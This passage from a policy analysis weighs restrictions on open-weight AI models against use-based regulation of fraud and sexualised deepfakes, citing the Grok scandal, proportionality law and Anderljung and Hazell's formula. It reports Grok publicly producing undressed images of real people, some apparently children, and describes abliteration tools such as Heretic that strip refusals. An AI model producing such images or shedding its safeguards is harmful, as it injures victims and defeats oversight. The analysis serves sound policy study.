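### The Grok scandal

The largest recent wave of sexualised fakes came from a closed service. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and Grok replied publicly with the altered pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days.

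These totals are not comparable with the 8,029 AI-generated items that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed as realistic CSAM in 2025. The larger estimate included people in underwear and swimwear, and many of the pictures would not meet a legal definition of CSAM or NCII. Even so, Grok produced a very large number of images in less than two weeks. It was already built into a social network full of photographs of real people, was free to try, and published the results where the victims and their acquaintances could see them. An offender with an open model has to find the photograph, run the software and distribute the picture as separate steps.

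X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced within a week that it had blocked Grok there from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily cut off access to Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. The number of sexualised images appearing publicly fell, but Reuters reporters who tested Grok in mid and late January still obtained such images from most of their requests, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

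The scandal is strong evidence that closed models shouldn't be assumed safe, as Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024. It also shows the advantage of being able to give orders to a model's operator. Governments knew which company to threaten, and one change to its software affected every user. If the same images had come from downloaded weights, neither xAI nor a regulator could have stopped them with such a change.

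Grok also shows a problem with using closed services as the comparison, because their rules can change. At the start of January, an open image editor might have seemed to add little harm, because anyone could get similar pictures from Grok. After X tightened its rules, the same editor would have added more harm. A regulator that intends to police closed services should therefore compare an open model with a properly policed service, so that one company's negligence doesn't excuse another company's release.

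### Fraud, spam and text harassment

Very little evidence on fraud distinguishes open models from closed ones, and there is even less for spam and harassment in text. The FBI's figures on AI-related fraud do not separate the two. WXXI News relays an example from the security company Alice, in which a member of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another member recommended Heretic, which removes safeguards from open models. The exchange shows that criminals know about such tools, but not that anyone lost money to a scam that used one.

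Heretic automates abliteration, which alters a model's weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The process can take a few minutes on a laptop that costs about $400. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. These counts measure supply rather than harm, since people also use such models for security research and legal pornography, or because they dislike being refused.

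Removing refusals probably matters less for fraud than for abuse imagery. A request to undress a child in a photograph is recognisable as abuse, but a request for a polite email asking a customer to confirm a payment could come from a bank or a thief, and a closed model will often write it for either. An open model helps a fraudster mainly because no company can notice a suspicious pattern across many requests and close the account.

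Writing may also be a small part of the cost of a crime. Suppose a gang spends $1,000 on a phishing campaign, with $100 going to someone who writes the messages and $900 to email accounts, fake websites and ways to collect the money. Replacing the writer with a closed model that costs $5 saves the gang $95, while a free open model saves $100. The open model therefore saves only $5 more, or 0.5 percent of the original budget. Kapoor and colleagues similarly thought that distributing disinformation and evading moderators probably cost far more than writing it.

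In a long investment scam, labour takes up much more of the budget. A closed model could save nearly as much of that labour as an open one if the company running the model did not notice the fraud. How much open weights add to this kind of fraud therefore depends on how well closed developers catch fraudsters, which is hard to judge from outside.

The lack of evidence against open models is not very reassuring. Developers of closed models can search their records for fraud and publish what they find, but developers of open models have no such records, so published cases would lean towards closed models even if most fraudsters used open ones. Police could learn more by recording which models they find on computers seized from scam operations. Until someone collects such evidence, a regulator cannot credibly claim that withholding a language model would reduce fraud by any particular amount.

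### Substitution

Restricting a model may prevent less harm than the model would cause, mainly because offenders may instead use a model they downloaded earlier or one from a foreign developer. Suppose an American developer withholds a model that would have contributed to 1,000 frauds a year. If 70 percent of the fraudsters use older models instead, 20 percent use a foreign one and 10 percent give up, withholding the model prevents 100 frauds a year. If a foreign developer publishes an equally good model after six months and the fraudsters who gave up adopt it, withholding prevents only 50 frauds in total.

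Foreign alternatives are available. Hedlin lists four Chinese models among the most capable open-weight models of September 2026. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) draws on a congressional report about their use in the United States. In August, 60 percent of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure omits people who run models on their own machines and mostly measures lawful customers looking for a low price, but it shows how quickly users adopt foreign models that are good enough. Fraudsters have no more reason than these customers to stay with American models.

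Removing a model from one website can also fail because people can get it from another. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identifies Hugging Face and Civitai as two of the largest repositories of open models. When Civitai deleted models of real people, archivists uploaded copies to Hugging Face and built a separate search site for them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a visitor to that site could enter a deleted model's name, old address or hash and get a link to the copy.

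Still, substitution is rarely complete. The older model may produce less convincing pictures, and a teenager who would have used a free website may not bother to install software. These obstacles deter casual offenders more than committed ones, so removal probably does more to stop classmates from making fake nudes than to stop users of the forums that the Internet Watch Foundation monitors. A regulator would need to estimate the effect on each group separately.

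If a fraudster can easily replace a withheld American model with a Chinese one, many honest businesses can too, and the restriction then harms them less than its critics predict. But its benefits may shrink more than its harms, because a hospital or a bank may avoid foreign models for legal or security reasons that would not deter a criminal.

A regulator also has to distinguish the effect of one release from the effect of a rule. Suppose two developers plan to publish equally capable models on the same day. Each can truthfully claim that its release adds no harm, because offenders would use the other model. But a rule that stopped both releases would prevent all the harm the two models add together. Estimates for single releases can therefore make a general rule look useless when it would work. This argument is weaker when one developer is in a country that will not adopt the rule.

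### The shifting baseline

Suppose a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the existing level of a harm. Ten models come out in turn, and each adds 5 percent to the level at the time. Every model passes the test easily. But if the level starts at 100, it is 105 after the first release, 110.25 after the second and about 163 after the tenth:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

The harm has risen by 63 percent without any developer breaking the rule. If each release instead added 9 percent, it would rise by 137 percent. The baseline shifts with each release. It also shifts in OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models and in DeepSeek's levels, although those measure capabilities rather than harm.

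The regulator could keep the starting level fixed and limit the total increase to 10 percent. The second release in the example would exceed that limit, because it would bring the level to 110.25. This rule is hard on the second developer, whose model is no more harmful than the first developer's, and it gives every company a reason to publish before its rivals. It also requires the regulator to work out what the level would have been without any of the releases. Fraud may rise because more people bank online or fall because banks improve their checks, and neither change has anything to do with open weights.

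Another remedy is a stricter test for each model. To keep the total increase from ten releases within 10 percent, the regulator could allow each to add no more than about 0.96 percent. No one could detect so small a change with existing data. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of still images fell by a third in 2025, and even that may reflect only where its analysts looked. A model could increase the true amount of abuse imagery by 5 percent without visibly changing the totals.

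A percentage limit would look more precise than such poor measurements can support. A better test would be whether a release gives offenders an ability they do not already have, such as realistic video or a convincing voice in a language that older models handle badly. Testers can check for this before the weights are public, while the number of victims is known only afterwards, if at all.

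## Weighing a restriction against its costs

Even when a release would add harm, a regulator has to decide whether preventing that harm is worth the benefits everyone else would lose under a restriction. Courts in many countries decide similar questions with a proportionality test when a government limits a right in order to protect the public. The test consists of four questions and has no numerical result. AI governance researchers Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell have proposed a formula for calculating one, but most of the figures it needs are still guesses.

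### The four steps of the proportionality test

British lawyers often take the test from a dispute about an Iranian bank, the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury had restricted the bank's access to Britain's financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. In a passage that the UK Human Rights Blog (2013) quotes, the majority of the judges set out four questions:

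1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Necessity: could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Balance: given all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

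A measure has to pass every step. The judges in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, a later case about sanctions, applied almost the same steps. The test binds governments, so a company that withholds its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, doesn't have to pass it.

A government might order a developer not to publish a general-purpose language model because fraudsters would use it. The order's aim is legitimate, since preventing fraud is an ordinary duty of the state.

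Suitability is less certain. The government only has to show that the order would help reduce fraud, not end it. But JD Supra explains that the Treasury lost its case partly because comparable banks kept their access to the British market, even though the risk was inherent in banking and not specific to Bank Mellat. An order against one developer would have the same flaw if fraudsters could download an equally good model from another. A rule for every developer in the country would be less arbitrary, but it still wouldn't cover foreign models.

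The government could reply that it only needs to give society time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between the first models with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer", during which society can build defences. She is writing about catastrophic misuse, but banks could use such a period too, though they might not finish in time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an example in which defenders with early access to a model need two years on average to deploy protection, while well-resourced adversaries find a substitute in three months on average. In that example, the defenders finish first only one time in nine, however long the public release is delayed.

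At the necessity step, an alternative can make the order unnecessary even if it works slightly less well. According to ICLR's report of *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, the judges considered whether a less intrusive measure would have significantly compromised the aim. Suppose withholding the model would prevent 100 frauds a year. If a one-day hold on large transfers to new payees would prevent 95 of them, the order is unnecessary. If the hold would prevent only 20, the order might pass this step, unless rules on use or milder conditions on release would do better.

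The last step is to compare what the victims would be spared with what everyone else would lose. At $40,000 each, the 100 frauds would cost $4 million. If two million people would have used the model and each loses $10 of value, the order would cost $20 million, five times what it would save. A judge would not decide on the money alone, because one person's ruin may matter more than many people's inconvenience. Even so, such an order would probably fail on present evidence, either because the government could not show that milder measures were inadequate or because it could not show that the order would prevent anything like 100 frauds.

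### Anderljung and Hazell's formula

The balancing step is the vaguest of the four, and it is here that a formula might help. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, start from what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the fact that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of a technology also hinders good ones. They estimate the tradeoff by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (misuses / uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average benefit of a use)

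Targetedness Ratio = share of misuse harm prevented / share of use value lost

Suppose the misuses of a model do $10 million of harm and its proper uses do $40 million of good, which gives a Value Ratio of 0.25. A restriction that prevents half of the harm and loses 5 percent of the good has a Targetedness Ratio of 10. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.5, the same as dividing the $5 million of harm prevented by the $2 million of value lost. A result above 1 favours the restriction. The totals should also include side effects. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it, which would make email less useful to everyone.

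One sentence of Anderljung and Hazell's 2023 preprint inverts the Targetedness Ratio, defining it as the share of use value lost divided by the share of harm prevented. This must be a slip, because a restriction would then score better the more legitimate use it prevented. Their equation puts the effect on misuse in the numerator, as above. The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), again treats restrictions that reduce use more than misuse as having an unfavourable tradeoff, which is consistent with the equation but not the sentence.

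The equation also splits targetedness into two parts: how often the restriction affects misuses compared with proper uses, and how strongly it affects each. A filter that catches 90 percent of misuses and 3 percent of proper uses scores 30 on the first part. Withholding the weights scores 1, because it affects every misuse and every proper use of the model. Its targetedness therefore depends entirely on how well misusers and proper users can each manage without the model.

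### Four releases with assumed numbers

In the first three cases below, withholding the weights prevents 30 percent of the misuse harm and loses 60 percent of the use value. This would happen if offenders found substitutes more easily than honest users did. In the fourth case, a ban affects offenders and honest users equally. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Release | Misuses | Average harm relative to average benefit | Value Ratio | Targetedness Ratio | Result |
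|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 1 per 1,000 uses | 50 times | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Video model | 1 per 20 uses | 50 times | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Weapons-capable model | 1 per 10 million uses | 1 billion times | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Abuse-specialised adapter | 9 per use | 50 times | 450 | 1 | 450 |

Withholding the language model prevents some harm but loses 40 times as much benefit, so the ratio of harm prevented to benefit lost is 0.025. Even if withholding prevented every misuse, the ratio would rise only to about 0.08. The harm prevented would equal the benefit lost only if there were one misuse for every 25 uses, or if the average misuse did 2,000 times as much harm as the average use does good.

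A factor of 50 is reasonable if a use means one message. A fraudster who needs 800 messages to steal $40,000 does $50 of harm with each, compared with perhaps $1 of benefit from an honest message. The factor could be higher if an AI agent ran a whole scam in one session. If an honest session is worth $20 and a fraudulent one does $40,000 of harm, the factor is 2,000 and the result is 1. But most attempts at fraud fail. If one fraudulent session in 100 succeeds, the average harm is $400, the factor is 20 and the result is 0.01. Better agents could greatly strengthen the case for withholding weights, but only if they also made fraud succeed more often or made misuse more common.

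Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering advanced language models only through controlled access as one way to curb spear phishing. They do not estimate the ratios for this proposal, and their own formula, used with the numbers above, would count heavily against it.

Small changes would reverse the case for withholding the video model. The result falls below 1 if withholding prevents less than 24 percent of the harm, if it loses more than 75 percent of the value, or if the average misuse does less than 40 times as much harm as an honest use does good. If a rival published an equivalent model and the share of harm prevented fell to 10 percent, the result would be about 0.4. But honest users could also switch to the rival's model, and if that reduced their loss to 20 percent, the result would return to 1.25.

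The rate of misuse could also be far higher than one per 20 uses. Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded roughly 655 requests to undress or sexualise someone and 426 other requests. If the first group are counted as misuses and the second as uses, there are about 1.5 misuses per use, and the result becomes 38 with the other assumptions unchanged. But apart from the problem of repeated requests, this rate describes one kind of web page and not everyone who runs such a model. A regulator who used it to justify withholding the weights would be relying on a misuse rate from a service that its operator could moderate.

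The result for the weapons-capable model is high even though misuse is extremely rare, because the average misuse is assumed to do a billion times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. Changing one estimate alone brings the result below 1 only if misuse is rarer than one in 500 million uses, the harm is less than 20 million times the benefit, or withholding the weights prevents less than 0.6 percent of the harm. The last of these is possible if the only people able to carry out such an attack belong to governments or well-funded groups that would get a similar model anyway. If the assumed rate and the assumed harm are both ten times too high, the result is 0.5. Errors of that size would not be surprising, since nobody has observed misuse on this scale.

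Anderljung and Hazell describe how, in 2021, two researchers altered MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. The danger is hard to contain because the researchers had built the program from public data and software, so other chemists could have done the same. Anderljung and Hazell still think it is worth reducing the number of people with this ability, and they put at least as much weight on screening orders for the materials.

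The adapter's result of 450 is the hardest to overturn. Misuses would have to fall from nine per lawful use to one per 50, or the ban would have to stop almost no offenders, for instance preventing 0.2 percent of the harm while destroying 90 percent of the lawful value. Anderljung and Hazell describe tools made to put people's likenesses into explicit images, such as the undressing app DeepNude, as "capabilities that we simply should prefer not to exist". Misclassifying an adapter is a more likely mistake. If an adapter that makes lawful erotic pictures of invented adults has one misuse per 1,000 lawful uses, the result of banning it is 0.05.

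A restriction may prevent little harm even when the score is high. An adapter with ten users could score 450, while a language model that scores 0.025 contributes to thousands of frauds. Banning the adapter is worthwhile if the ban costs little to enforce. The frauds are a reason to look for a more targeted measure than withholding the language model.

The formula counts every benefit, however small, so it also relies on the disputed view that harms to different people add up. A regulator applying limited aggregation would leave out most of the language model's benefits as minor conveniences. If only 2 percent of the total value came from uses serious enough to count, the result would rise from 0.025 to 1.25, assuming the frauds are serious enough to count in full. The choice between moral theories can therefore affect the result as much as any of the measurements.

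### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Much of the public argument about the downsides of restriction has come from companies. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed the open letter against prohibiting open weights (Lichtenberg, 2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the signatories were reacting to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories.

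The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. In the version Microsoft published, they argue that open models let small companies, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying the highest prices for every task. They expect competition to lower costs among developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories also say that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They ask governments to avoid premature restrictions and to pay for computing power and shared training resources.

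Many of the signatories would profit from this policy because they sell the chips, servers or software that people need to run open models. Some, including OpenAI and Google, also sell access to closed models, so defending their main product does not fully explain their support.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He disputed their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to develop and distribute protection. He wanted models tested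 before release to settle such questions.

Amodei also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do little to reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He preferred to limit China's access to advanced chips and to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic sells closed models and, as its critics had pointed out, would gain from a ban on open ones. His opposition to a ban therefore goes against the company's immediate commercial interest, although his doubts about open models are consistent with it.

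Neither the signatories nor Amodei discussed fraud or abuse imagery, but Amodei's point about lawful businesses applies to fraud at least as well as to weapons. A rule that honest companies obey and fraudsters ignore has a very low Targetedness Ratio.

### Research, competition, privacy and defence

If researchers lose access to advanced models, society becomes less able to find the models' flaws, as Anderljung and Hazell point out. Someone who studies a model through an API sees only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, they can also examine the calculations in between, retrain the model to see which abilities return, and repeat the experiment years later on an identical copy. A developer could reduce this loss by giving approved researchers private access, but the developer would then be choosing its own critics.

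The cost to competition is easier to estimate in dollars. Commey cites a claim by Meta that running its open model Llama 3.1 405B on a customer's own equipment cost about half as much as using GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. A company that spent $200,000 a year on the closed service would save about $100,000 if the claim held for its work. Meta has an interest in this figure, and both models are now old. Withholding a new model would also cost customers less than this saving if they could use another open model that is nearly as good. People who insist on evidence of marginal harm should also require evidence of marginal benefit.

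The privacy that open models provide depends less on which models are available than on whether any of them is good enough. A law firm can use an older open model and keep its clients' documents on its own computers. Offenders who avoid cloud services get the same privacy, and no restriction on weights can take it away from them without also taking it away from the law firm.

The best recent example of a defensive use is Hugging Face's response to an attack by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model without a supplier's restrictions, but not that everybody must be able to download it, because closed developers could give special access to people who investigate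 break-ins. Such access would have to be ready before an attack, though, and small organisations might not qualify for it.

### Who is delayed by withholding

Commey compares withholding weights with releasing them openly, using a mathematical model of sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders. If the weights are withheld, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. If they do so at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of still lacking a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, the sophisticated adversary has a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defender has a 50 percent chance. If the weights are equally useful to both, publishing them therefore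 adds more to the defender's expected capability at that point.

That does not determine which policy is better, because a unit of attacking ability may do more harm than a unit of defending ability prevents. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If the rates of finding substitutes are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' ability as to defenders'.

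Opportunistic offenders, such as teenagers who would not bother to install software, rarely look hard for a substitute. Withholding a model's weights therefore denies them almost all the benefit they would get from its release, unless an equivalent is already easy to find.

Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that controlled access, in which the weights stay private, was the best of four policies in 18.3 percent of them. This share rose from 2.5 percent in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. The costs of restriction mattered about as much, since the share fell from 31.5 percent in the quarter with the lowest assumed benefits of openness to 6.5 percent in the quarter with the highest. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of values Commey allowed. Controlled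 access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with a narrower range and in 32.3 percent with a wider one.

This pattern is a problem for the view that only catastrophes can justify withholding weights. Withholding most delays opportunistic offenders, who cause most diffuse harm, while a government or well-funded group planning a large attack is likely to find other means. Supporters of that view can answer that a capable enough model might let an unskilled individual cause a disaster, and that an irreversible loss justifies more caution. Both points also favour control in Commey's model. But they depend on who would carry out the attack, and a threshold based only on the size of the harm does not account for that.

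### Model weights and the First Amendment

A restriction on publishing weights may also limit expression. In the United States, the First Amendment prevents governments from restricting speech without strong justification, though it does not stop a company from withholding its own model. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

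Supporters of First Amendment protection for weights can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning less clearly applies to weights, because people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas a training program produces weights, and no one can read billions of them for their meaning. But researchers do study weights and share them to communicate results, and many users rely on models to make pictures and texts that are clearly speech.

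A court might also accept that weights are speech and still allow a restriction on what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated code as speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted films, because the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed. A government that restricted weights to prevent fraud would probably argue that it was also targeting function.

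Courts examine such a law more closely if it restricts speech because of its content. The government must then normally show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available. If the law targets something else, the government needs an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Lawyers call this matching of means to ends narrow tailoring, and it is similar to the necessity step in the proportionality test. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down 35-foot exclusion zones around abortion clinics in Massachusetts, partly because the state had not shown that it had seriously tried less intrusive measures. A government that withheld a language model because of fraud would have to explain why prosecutions and checks by banks were not enough.

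Licensing raises another problem because it stops people from publishing until an official agrees. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and seek a prompt ruling from a judge. An agency that needed months to test a model would find it hard to meet similar rules for weights.

The most relevant decision on abuse imagery is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned images that appeared to show minors in sexual conduct, even if nobody had photographed a real child. The Supreme Court had already allowed bans on sexual images of real children because producing them involves abuse. In *Ashcroft*, it held that this reasoning did not cover wholly virtual images, which recorded no crime and whose production had no victim. The government argued that such images might encourage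 abusers, help them groom children, and make it harder to prosecute people with real images. The Court found that these arguments did not justify banning lawful speech.

The decision's protection is limited. The First Amendment still does not protect obscene images, even computer-generated ones. The Court also left alone a separate ban on altering pictures of identifiable children, and noted that such pictures affect the interests of real children. Someone who uses an adapter trained on recordings of Olivia's abuse is producing images of a real person from records of real crimes, so the Court's reasoning about images without victims fits that case badly.

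It fits a general-purpose model much better. If a legislature cannot ban lawful images just because some viewers may commit crimes, it will struggle to ban a model with many lawful uses just because some users may commit fraud. The government would have to argue that it is regulating a tool rather than speech, and present evidence that the restriction would reduce fraud. An abuse-specialised model is easier to restrict on either theory, if the law defines it narrowly enough to spare models that make lawful images.

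Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the outcome in *Ashcroft*, thought the government might have a compelling reason to regulate a narrow category of lawful images if changes in technology let defendants escape conviction by claiming that real images were computer-generated. The "deepfake defence" that the Internet Watch Foundation describes is a claim of this kind. To justify a ban with it, the government would need to show that the defence was defeating prosecutions, not merely that defendants had tried it.

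## Regulating use instead of weights

A government that wants less fraud or abuse imagery can regulate the people who misuse models, and the platforms, app stores, banks and telephone companies whose services these people need, instead of restricting model weights. If such rules would work nearly as well as withholding weights, withholding them fails the necessity step of the proportionality test. Advocates of use-based regulation often argue that governments should not regulate models at all.

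### The argument from context

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A model cannot distinguish a marketer who wants a persuasive email from a fraudster who wants one, because the text may be the same. For example, a message asking a customer to pay an overdue bill into a new account could come from a supplier that has changed banks or from a thief. The model receives only the request, but an email provider can see that the sender has written to 50,000 strangers, and a bank can see that the new account opened last week.

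Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that people will use a general-purpose model only for good, any more than they can for a pen or a computer. He also feared that rules strict enough to attempt this would concentrate power in the few organisations still allowed to use the best models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thinks governments should regulate the finished product. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also wants governments to regulate applications rather than research and development.

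The argument is very strong for text but weaker for abuse imagery, because no fact about the sender or recipient makes a sexual image of a real child innocent. Context matters for images of adults, since a model cannot detect from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. Ng's comparison also has limits, because governments restrict some weapon ingredients, such as chemical weapon precursors, and an adapter specialised for abuse is more like a part made for a bomb than like a motor.

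Advocates of use-based regulation must also assume that someone who sees the context can act in time. A bank can stop a suspicious transfer, but a hospital that sees the first patients in an engineered pandemic is too late to prevent the virus's release. The argument from context therefore supports use-based regulation better for fraud than for catastrophes, which roughly matches the view that only catastrophic harms justify restricting weights.

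### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell call the steps by which misuse causes harm the Misuse Chain. Somebody acquires the capabilities they need, carries out the misuse and harms a victim, and then others respond. Governments can intervene at each step:

| Step | Scam with a cloned voice | Fake nude of a classmate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | telephone companies check who is calling; banks check who opens accounts | app stores remove apps; platforms reject advertisements for them |
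| Act | criminal law forbids fraud | criminal law forbids making or sharing the image |
| Harm | the victim's bank delays the transfer | platforms remove the image |
| Response | banks repay the victim; police look for the gang | police or the school deal with the offender |

Weight restrictions also belong in the first row, but they affect only one of the capabilities an offender needs. A gang with a perfect voice clone still needs a telephone line and an account to receive the money. Anderljung and Hazell note that propagandists need social media accounts that look authentic, and mention small subscription fees as one obstacle. Such a fee could also hinder sellers of abuse tools. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes about 45,000 probably automated or fake accounts on X that have promoted one undressing service since April 2025. At $8 a month each, they would cost their operator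 $360,000 a month, while an ordinary user would pay $8.

Measures early in the chain can also make later ones work better. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a company running a model could make its output traceable, so that police with a warrant could find out who requested it. Nobody can require this of a person who runs downloaded weights at home. Open weights therefore make it harder to regulate use, even though their supporters often recommend regulating use instead of restricting weights.

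Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted well. Because of the first condition, it matters how well those other measures have worked.

### Offences and the 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main American law on intimate deepfakes, makes it illegal to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires websites and social media companies to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice. President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process, according to International Business Times UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. CBS News pointed out that the act does not target the tools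 that make the images. England and Wales have gone further since early 2026 by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult, even if the creator never shares it.

Removal helps most if it comes before most people have seen the image. Suppose half of an image's total views come on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. If the victim complains immediately and the platform takes the full 48 hours, 75 percent of the views have already happened. If the victim needs a day to discover the image, the figure is 87.5 percent. At a school, where everyone in a class may see a picture within an hour, removal can do even less about the first humiliation, though it can still keep an employer from finding the image years later.

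The victim also has to find the image and complain, possibly to several platforms. A short deadline gives platforms little time to check a complaint, so they may remove lawful pictures to be safe. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the duty only in May 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well platforms comply.

Prosecution is also difficult when many of the offenders are children. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers. More than half said they had used an undressing tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. The first figure includes teenagers who only made pictures of themselves, and a sample of 557 may not represent the country. But if 1 percent of the roughly 25 million American teenagers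 had shared a fake nude of someone else, there would be 250,000 offenders. Prosecutors could try only a small share of them, and few people would want every 14-year-old among them to have a criminal record.

### App stores and advertisers

Teenagers find undressing tools through a small number of companies, which are easier to regulate than the teenagers themselves. On 2 December 2026, when an EU ban on AI systems that generate abuse imagery began to apply, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main route to these tools. The Commission asked the companies whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests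 do not mean that anyone has broken the law, but the inquiry could lead to fines, according to Kommersant's Russian news report *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026).

Apple and Google already forbid nudify apps, but some still get into their stores. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 in Apple's store in January 2026, and Apple said it had removed 24, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. The watchdog looked again a few months later and published *Dangerous by Design*, after which Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven. Apple told Business Today (2026) that it had also rejected many such apps on its own initiative. Nobody outside the company can check how many, so the watchdog's findings can't establish what share of these apps Apple blocks.

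Many of the apps are marketed as harmless fun, such as putting a friend's face on an actor. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 such face-swapping apps from the two stores, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online. Of these, 109 produced non-consensual nudes, 16 refused only some of the researchers' attempts, and 30 refused consistently. The problem of general-purpose tools therefore comes up again in app stores, but it is easier to solve there. A store can require developers to add a filter, and can remove the app if they refuse, without ending harmless face-swapping.

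Advertising has been even harder to clean up. In September 2026, AI Forensics, the watchdog that studied Hugging Face's Spaces, reported a network of more than 444 nudification apps and 84,000 advertisements. Indicator found that Meta ran more than 25,000 such advertisements in 2025, despite promising a crackdown that June. The Los Angeles Times' *China-linked AI ‘nudify’ ads flooded Facebook and Instagram, watchdog says* (2026) reports some 7,600 placed by a single Chinese reseller, GatherOne. These numbers do not show whether the problem is growing, because each group counted only what its own method could find.

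In a 2026 audit of at least 11,000 advertisements, Indicator found 5,909 for websites or publishers that it had already reported to Meta, so checking against a list of those reports would have caught about half of the advertisements. American Sunlight Project's *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown* reports that advertisers in the EU could enter "AB" or "111" as the name of the payer, which defeats a legal duty to disclose who paid. For the same apps, Meta showed accurate business names in Singapore and Taiwan. According to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026), Meta also failed to detect 332 advertisements that themselves contained CSAM, and took days to remove some.

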